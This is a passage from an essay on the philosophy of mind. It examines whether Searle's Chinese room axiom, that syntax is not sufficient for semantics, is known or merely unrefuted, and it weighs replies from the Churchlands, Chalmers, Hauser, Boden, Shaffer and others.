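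Until December, no one had found an operator on a Hilbert space without an invariant subspace, though mathematicians had looked for decades. Their failure was only weak evidence that none existed. The operators that are easiest to study have a convenient structure, which often helps to prove that they have invariant subspaces, so the search was unlikely to find an exception. Mathematicians had also proved that large classes of operators have invariant subspaces, but no theorem covered all operators.

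### Questions to ask about a "cannot"

Three questions help in judging any claim that something cannot be done.

An impossibility claim needs to specify the class of things it covers. Wantzel's result is about an unmarked ruler and a compass, and it no longer holds if the ruler is marked. Claims about computers also differ in what they cover. Hattiangadi and Schoubye's "cannot" concerns today's language models. Extending it to every possible digital computer would require reasons that apply to all of them.

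**Which premises does the proof depend on?** One way to find out is to drop a premise and see what becomes possible. Without premise 2, von Neumann's formula no longer follows for the sorted groups, and the particles in the table can have their values. A premise that looks like a definition or a harmless extension of a known rule deserves the same test, because the proof may depend mostly on it.

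**How does anyone know each premise?** A premise may follow from definitions, as Wantzel's do, or from a law with much independent support. It may also generalize from familiar cases to ones nobody has examined. Physicists knew that averages add up in every quantum state, but this gave them no reason to expect averages to add up in groups sorted by hidden variables. Or a premise may persuade people only because they can't imagine how it could be false. Searle's proof is therefore only as good as his grounds for the axiom that syntax is not sufficient for semantics.

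## Whether "syntax is not sufficient for semantics" is known or only unrefuted

Searle's impossibility claim depends on his third axiom, that syntax by itself neither constitutes meaning nor is sufficient for it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) opens the case against machine understanding with this axiom, and describes the field as "deeply divided" over whether language models understand what they read and write. Nobody has refuted the axiom by producing a program that everyone accepts as sufficient for meaning. But a proof needs premises known to be true, and an unrefuted premise may still be false.

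### A dark room with a magnet

In January 1990 *Scientific American* printed Searle's axioms alongside *Could a Machine Think?*, an opposing article by the philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland. The Churchlands agree with Searle that the room doesn't understand Chinese, but they reject his proof. They write that his third axiom, that syntax is not sufficient for semantics, may be true, but that Searle "cannot rightly pretend to know that it is". They estimate that it carries 90 per cent of the weight of his conclusion that programs are not sufficient for minds. Researchers who try to produce thought by manipulating symbols are betting that the axiom is false, so Searle can't simply assume it. He needs the Chinese room to establish it.

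To show that the room fails to do so, the Churchlands construct a parallel argument about light. In 1864 the physicist James Clerk Maxwell suggested that light consists of electromagnetic waves. The Churchlands imagine a critic of the time who answers him as follows.

1. Electricity and magnetism are forces.
2. The essential property of light is luminance, or brightness.
3. Forces by themselves neither constitute luminance nor are sufficient for it.
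4. Therefore electricity and magnetism neither constitute light nor are sufficient for it.

The critic supports step 3 with an experiment. A man in a dark room pumps a bar magnet up and down. According to Maxwell, the moving magnet sends out electromagnetic waves, so the room should contain light, but it stays pitch-black. The critic finds it inconceivable that anybody could produce light just by moving forces around.

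The man sees nothing because his hand is too slow, by a factor of about 10¹⁵. If he moves the magnet up and down once a second, each wave is about 300,000 kilometres long, while waves of visible light are less than a thousandth of a millimetre long. His waves are also much too weak to affect a human eye. They are still the same kind of thing as light, so Maxwell could truthfully say that the room is full of it. The Churchlands expect that an audience in the 1860s would have laughed at Maxwell for saying so. A better reply would have been that step 3 assumes what is in dispute, that the dark room reveals nothing about the nature of light, and that only further research could settle whether electromagnetic waves behave as light does. The Churchlands recommend the same reply to anyone presented with Searle's room, which seems "semantically dark".

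The parallel shows that an argument of this form can have a false conclusion even when its third step seems obvious and a vivid experiment supports it, but it doesn't show that Searle's third axiom is false. Maxwell also had positive evidence that light is electromagnetic, because the speed he calculated for electromagnetic waves from electrical measurements was close to the measured speed of light. Supporters of strong AI have no comparable result about meaning, and the Churchlands don't claim one. They thought traditional programs, which apply explicit rules to symbols, would probably never think, because these programs performed badly at tasks that brains do quickly, such as recognizing objects. They had more hope for networks modelled on the brain.

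### Do symbols have causal powers?

Searle replied in the same issue that the two cases differ. The physicists' account of light is causal "right down to the ground", because electromagnetic waves are physical things whose effects research could discover. A 0 or a 1, considered as a symbol, has no physical properties, and its only power is to bring about the program's next step when the machine is running. Searle concluded that nobody needs to wait for research into the hidden powers of 0s and 1s, because everything relevant about them is already known.

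Searle argues that if "syntax" means an abstract pattern, the Churchlands' comparison with electromagnetism fails, because an abstract pattern has no causal powers. If it means the physical machine running the program, he says, the comparison works but doesn't help strong AI, which holds that the machine's physical features are irrelevant.

The recipe parody answers the first half of this dilemma. In *The Conscious Mind*, Chalmers gives the parody the same form as Searle's argument: recipes are only syntax, syntax is not sufficient for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe is not sufficient for making a cake.

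The premises are true but the conclusion is false, because the argument moves from the written recipe to what happens when somebody follows it. Chalmers finds the same move in Searle's argument. A program is purely syntactic, but a machine that runs it is a physical system whose parts affect one another, and it is the machine that might have thoughts. Hauser (1997), in *Searle's Chinese Box*, supports this by comparing a copy of a program stored on a disk with a copy that is running. The two have exactly the same syntax, so the difference between them is not syntactic, and nobody proposed that the stored copy can think.

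One weakness of the parody is that a cake's crumbliness comes partly from the flour listed in its recipe, whereas a program lists no ingredients. The parody still shows that Searle's argument needs more than the fact that programs are syntactic, but it gives no reason to think that running a program produces anything mental.

The second half of Searle's dilemma overlooks what supporters of strong AI may mean when they call the hardware irrelevant. They may mean only that many materials would do, as long as the parts affect one another in the way the program requires. A stone arch stands because of how its blocks press against each other. An arch of brick or ice can stand for the same reason, but a drawing of an arch holds up nothing. Different materials can share the arrangement that keeps a real arch standing.

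Searle would answer with his example of digestion. A computer model of a stomach could reproduce every stage of digestion and how each leads to the next, but it still wouldn't digest a pizza. Some properties depend on organization, such as an arch's ability to stand, and others depend on particular chemistry, such as digestion. The two sides disagree about which kind intentionality is, and the third axiom can't settle this because it is already one of the two answers.

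Chalmers argues that consciousness depends on organization. He imagines a Chinese speaker looking at a red apple while her neurons are replaced, one at a time, with tiny demons that send the signals the neurons would have sent. Then one demon takes over the work of two and records both neurons' states on slips of paper. The mergers continue until a single demon is working among billions of slips, which makes the system a Chinese room. The parts affect one another in the same pattern at every stage, so the speaker keeps saying the same things. If the final system has no experiences, they must have faded or disappeared along the way while she continued to report a bright red apple. Chalmers finds it implausible that she could be so wrong about her own experience, so he concludes that the final system has the experiences she started with.

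The argument carries over to intentionality only in part. A thought might lose its object without any feeling fading, so she would have no experience to be wrong about. The corresponding claim would be that she couldn't go on talking sensibly about apples while her thoughts gradually stopped being about them. Searle would deny this, because he thinks the Chinese room produces sensible talk without thought. The replacements make his position look strange, since he would have to say that her thoughts lost their meaning at some point although nothing in her conversation changed. But this objection, like the Chinese room, appeals to what people find hard to believe.

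### Chinese, chess or share prices

When the Churchlands accused Searle of assuming what he had to prove, he answered that he had spent little time defending the axiom because he takes it to be a logical truth. He says that anyone who tries to imagine it false will run into inconsistencies.

In his demonstration, Searle supposes that some undetected Chinese thinking really is going on in the room, and asks what makes the symbols into thoughts in Chinese. A defender might answer that the programmers spoke Chinese and wrote the rules to process information in Chinese. Searle then imagines that he gets bored in the room and decides to treat the symbols as moves in a chess game, while someone looking in through the window finds that she can read them all as predictions about the stock market. He asks whether the system is now producing a Chinese meaning, a chess meaning or both. He sees no limit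 to the number of readings, and concludes that the symbols have no meaning of their own.

His conclusion goes beyond the example. One reading of something can be correct even if people can read it in many ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a photograph of Alan Turing. Somebody may take it for a picture of another man, but it is still a picture of Turing because of how it was made. Similarly, Searle would still be talking about lunch if a spy used a codebook to read his remarks as chess moves.

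Searle would say that he attaches a meaning to his words, whereas a computer attaches none. But this reply relies on the difference between people and computers that he introduced the many readings to establish. Hauser makes a similar point about a cherry farmer. In practice, nobody doubts that "cherry" in her spreadsheet refers to cherries, just as nobody doubts it when she talks about her crop. Philosophers can construct strange alternative readings of the spreadsheet, but they can do the same for her speech and thoughts.

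The example does support a narrower claim, that the form of a program doesn't settle what its symbols are about. Choi's multiplication program, which could be about sheep or floors, raised the same difficulty. Even some philosophers sympathetic to computational theories see this as a serious problem. Jerome Wakefield, for instance, defends the idea that scientists may revise ordinary notions of meaning, but argues that computational accounts leave meaning indeterminate.

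In Searle's example, however, nothing connects the symbols with hamburgers, chessboards or shares. Suppose the same program runs in a robot in a restaurant kitchen. One symbol appears whenever the camera faces a hamburger, and it causes the arm to put the hamburger on a plate. The woman at the window can still read this symbol as a bishop's move, but her reading doesn't explain why it appears when the camera faces a hamburger. According to a causal theory of content, her reading is wrong. So the many readings may show that a program doesn't fix what its symbols mean, but they leave open whether something about a running machine and its connections could.

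Whether this helps strong AI depends on what counts as an input. Searle describes strong AI as the view that the right program "with the right inputs and outputs" is enough for a mind. If the inputs can include light from hamburgers, a supporter of strong AI can use the kitchen robot as an example, but if they must be strings of characters, the robot has more than strong AI says is needed. Searle still denies that the robot's symbols mean anything to it, but he needs a different argument for that than the one about chess and share prices.

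### What kind of truth is the axiom?

Searle also says that "at one level" the axiom is true by definition. The axiom can be read in at least three ways, and his claim is correct for one of them.

| What the axiom could mean | What supports it | Would it rule out a mind produced by a program? |
|---|---|---|
| Some formal systems have no meaning | Logic exercises whose symbols nobody has interpreted | No, because the right programs might be exceptions |
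| The definition of "syntax" doesn't imply meaning | The definition | No, because things have properties that their definitions leave out |
| Running a formal program, however complex, is never enough to produce meaning | The Chinese room and the many readings | Yes |

Hauser points out that the first reading is certainly true but makes the proof invalid. The second is also true, and it refutes anyone who thinks that "having a mind" *means* running a certain program. Likewise, nothing in the definition of "force" mentions brightness, yet physicists discovered through empirical investigation that electromagnetic waves are light. Searle needs the third reading to rule out minds that come from programs, but the definition of syntax doesn't establish it.

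The argument also depends on whether "sufficient" means logically or naturally sufficient. Given the laws of nature, letting go of a stone is enough to make it fall, but there is no contradiction in describing a stone that stays in the air. Chalmers defends strong AI only in the natural sense. He accepts that it is logically possible for a system to run the right program without having any experiences, but adds that the same is true of brains, since nothing in a description of neurons logically guarantees that anyone feels anything. Searle holds that brains cause minds, so he can't require a logical guarantee from programs when brains don't provide one. If he requires only a natural connection, the claim that programs lack it can't be a logical truth.

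Shaffer (2009) argues in *A Logical Hole in the Chinese Room* that the thought experiment supports only the claim that a man following rules doesn't understand Chinese. Searle needs the stronger claim that no syntax could be enough for understanding, which Shaffer calls "unproved and highly questionable". He describes a possible world that differs from ours at most in having a law of nature by which meaning emerges once a system of symbols becomes rich enough. In that world, the man in the room might understand nothing because his system was too simple, while a richer one understood Chinese. Shaffer sees no contradiction in this. *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025) concludes from the same gap that Searle has set the task of explaining how a system can understand Chinese when the part that handles the symbols doesn't.

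Shaffer's world is weaker evidence than he suggests, because people can describe impossible things without noticing that they are impossible. Somebody could describe a world with a special law that lets people double the cube with an unmarked ruler and a compass. The description sounds consistent, and we know it isn't only because Wantzel proved algebraically that the construction is impossible. So Shaffer hasn't shown that meaning could emerge from syntax. But Searle claims that denying the axiom leads to inconsistencies, so he has to produce one, and he didn't do that with the chess example.

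### When "I can't imagine it" is a good reason

The Churchlands think the axiom's appeal comes from a failure of imagination, and they list distinguished people who made similar mistakes. Bishop Berkeley found it unintelligible that compression waves in the air could be enough for sound. William Blake and Goethe found it inconceivable that small particles could be enough for light. Well into the twentieth century, some people couldn't imagine how lifeless matter could be enough for life, however it was organized. Dennett accuses philosophers in general of mistaking a failure of imagination for an insight into necessity.

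In an older thought experiment, Gottfried Leibniz imagined a machine that could think and feel, enlarged until a visitor could walk into it as into a mill. The visitor would see parts pushing one another and nothing that explained a perception. Leibniz concluded that perception must belong to a simple substance, not to a machine. But a visitor to an enlarged brain would likewise see only cells that release chemicals onto one another. Searle thinks that brains produce thoughts, so he has to agree that looking for thought among the parts is a poor test of whether something thinks.

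The Churchlands make a similar complaint about Searle's gym, in which people play the parts of the units in a network. A brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with some 1,000 connections each. A full simulation, with a person for every neuron and a child running along every connection, would need about 10¹⁴ people, more than the population of 10,000 Earths. Nobody can picture such a system, so nobody can tell by picturing it whether it would understand anything. The Churchlands say that if somebody built it faithfully, we should assume by default that it would think, though they don't claim to know that it would.

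Dennett (1987), in *Fast Thinking*, suspects a more specific confusion. The man in the room is not aware of what the Chinese symbols mean. Dennett thinks Searle treats this as proof that the symbols have no meaning for the system, when it shows at most that manipulating symbols doesn't produce *awareness* of meaning. This difference matters less if, as Searle believes, original intentionality has to be at least potentially conscious. Without that premise, a person can vividly imagine the room from the man's point of view and still learn nothing about whether the system has states about hamburgers.

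The best answer to the charge is that some things are inconceivable because they are impossible. Suppose a woman cuts two opposite corners off a chessboard and tries to cover the remaining 62 squares with 31 dominoes, each covering two neighbouring squares. After an hour she can't picture a way to do it, but that doesn't show there isn't one. Then she notices that the two missing corners were the same colour, so the board now has 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. Every domino covers one square of each colour, so the dominoes can't cover the board. She still can't imagine a solution, but now she knows this is because none exists.

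A defender of Searle can also argue that every proof has to start with something people simply see to be true, and that the third axiom might be such a starting point. Nobody asks for a proof that no one is taller than herself, for example. Searle can add that light was still mysterious in 1864, whereas people thoroughly understand syntax, including 0s and 1s, because they invented it.

This is a good defence of intuition in general, but it covers only half of what the axiom says. To know that one thing isn't enough for another, you have to understand both. Marta could rule out the church key because she had measured both the key and the drawer. Searle understands syntax well, but there are several competing theories of semantics, and according to some of them a machine's states could meet the requirements. People who understand the word "taller" agree that nobody is taller than herself,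 but people who have studied syntax and semantics all their lives disagree about the axiom. It may still be true, but their disagreement makes "one can simply see that it is true" a weak reason for accepting it.

### What makes neurons suitable?

Searle's claims about biology have a similar problem. He compares intentionality to photosynthesis and lactation, which depend on particular chemical processes, and he doubts that metal and silicon have the right causal powers. In *Escaping from the Chinese Room* (1988), the British philosopher and cognitive scientist Margaret Boden rejects the idea that computer hardware "obviously" lacks powers that the protein in nerve cells has.

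Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Boden's Reply*, a set of lecture notes on Boden's chapter, explains why she thinks the comparison with photosynthesis misleads. Biologists know that photosynthesis produces carbohydrates and how chlorophyll helps, so they can say what a substitute for chlorophyll would have to do and test whether a given substance does it. For intentionality, people disagree about what the product is, and nobody knows which properties of neurons bring it about. Neurons must be suitable, since brains do produce intentionality, but without knowing what makes them suitable, nobody can inspect silicon and see that it lacks the crucial property.

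Boden suspects that the crucial property is the ability to carry information. On this view, the light-sensitive cells in the eye matter because they detect light and pass the information on, and some electronic devices can do that too. The Churchlands cite the engineer Carver Mead, whose group built an artificial retina and an artificial cochlea (the part of the ear that turns sound into nerve signals). The chips contained no brain chemicals, yet they responded to real light and sound with output much like that of the organs they copied. This shows that the chemicals are unnecessary for those early stages of perception, but not that they are unnecessary for thought. The Churchlands themselves say that the artificial retina doesn't *see* anything, because there is no brain behind it.

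Boden's point removes a reason for saying that silicon is unsuitable, but gives no reason to believe that it is suitable. Searle could accept this more easily than his tone suggests. Whitmer, in *Intentionality, Artificial Intelligence and the Causal Powers of the Brain*, quotes him as saying that it is "a testable empirical claim" whether silicon could replace the electrochemical basis of intentionality in a damaged brain. Whitmer, who defends Searle, imagines silicon chips replacing every neuron in a brain and thinks Searle would allow that the person's intentional states might survive. But Searle rules out that the chips could do this solely by running a program.

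Boden's second objection is to the axiom that programs are purely syntactic. The man in the room has to understand the English rules, and a computer likewise has to respond to its instructions by doing what they prescribe. She concludes that a program has at least a minimal kind of meaning for the machine that runs it. Even if she is right, this meaning concerns the machine's own operations, such as copying a symbol from one place to another, and does not bring the machine any closer to having thoughts about hamburgers.

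### If the axiom is true

In his 1990 article, Searle lists several things that do not follow from his claim that no program is ever enough for original intentionality.

- It would not follow that "a computer cannot think". Searle counts anything that people can simulate on a computer as a computer itself. Brains qualify at some level of description, and brains think.
- It would not follow that only living things can think. Brains are the only things that people know to think, but they might find others elsewhere in the universe or build them. Searle regards this question as "up for grabs".
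- It would not even refute somebody who says that, for all anyone knows, computers with the right programs might be thinking. Strong AI makes the bolder claim that such computers *must* be thinking, because running the program is all there is to it.

Later in the article, he notes that his computers give off heat and make humming and crunching noises, and asks whether there is a logically compelling reason why they could not also give off consciousness. He answers no. He calls the idea scientifically "out of the question", but says that the Chinese room argument was never supposed to refute it.

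These remarks are consistent because the open question is whether any kind of artificial system could think, while the possibility dismissed is that ordinary hardware produces consciousness as a by-product. But that dismissal is a judgement of probability, not a proof of impossibility, and it needs evidence about hardware. The nearest thing to such evidence in the article is a description of how specific the brain's mechanisms are. For example, certain kinds of thirst occur when a substance called angiotensin II makes particular neurons fire in the hypothalamus.

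Hauser explains why this kind of evidence is limited. A petrol engine's power depends on the volume its pistons sweep. An electric motor has no pistons but still produces power, using electrical properties that contribute nothing to the power of a petrol engine. Similarly, even if a complete account of how brains produce thoughts mentioned nothing that computers have, computers might still produce thoughts in another way. The specific chemistry of thirst is a reason to doubt that a laptop gets thirsty the way people do, but it is weaker evidence about whether any of the laptop's states are about something.

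### From programs to machines

The claim that a program alone is not enough for intentionality is much weaker than the claim that no machine running a program has intentionality. In *Re*, a post to an internet discussion group, Chalmers (1990) states the strong AI thesis and what Searle has to show to refute it. The table also includes the claim that people often take Searle to have proved.

| Claim | What it says |
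|---|---|
| Strong AI | There is a program such that everything that runs it has a mind |
| The denial of strong AI | For every program, something could run it without having a mind |
| No computer has a mind | Nothing that runs a program has a mind |

To establish the second claim, Searle needs only one mindless system for each program, and he offers himself in the room. That leaves open whether other systems running the same program have minds. The third claim is false by Searle's own account, because he says that brains run programs too, and brains have minds. Even restricted to electronic computers, it doesn't follow from the second. In *Response*, a short reply to Whitmer, Eudaly accepts that computers don't think in virtue of running programs, but observes that "we cannot even infer that digital computers don't think".

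An argument that does reach the machines would need another premise.

1. Running a program is never sufficient for original intentionality.
2. Nothing else about a digital computer is sufficient for it either, alone or together with the program. "Anything else" includes the computer's material, the way its parts affect one another, its connections with the world and its history.
3. A thing has original intentionality only if something about it is sufficient for it.
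4. Therefore, no digital computer has original intentionality.

Hardly anybody would dispute step 3, so step 2 is the one that needs an argument. Searle sometimes seems to give one when he says that no computer, "qua computer", has anything that the man in the room lacks. But "qua computer" excludes everything except the program, so this claim repeats step 1.

Hauser considers another candidate, the claim that no existing computer has causal powers equal to a brain's. Readers may supply this claim themselves when they hear that anything with a mind needs such powers. If "equal" means equal in every respect, the claim is true but irrelevant, because a computer might not need all of a brain's powers to have a mind, just as dynamite can kill people without having all the powers of an atomic bomb. If "equal" means only "sufficient to produce a mind", the claim is the conclusion itself. A useful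 version would have to name the powers that matter and show that computers lack them, which nobody can do without a theory of what intentionality requires.

If original intentionality requires a body that keeps itself going, as Bishop and Nasuto suggest, an ordinary laptop lacks it whether or not the axiom about syntax and semantics is true. But this would apply only to machines without such a body. A computer that controlled an artificial organism would need separate consideration.
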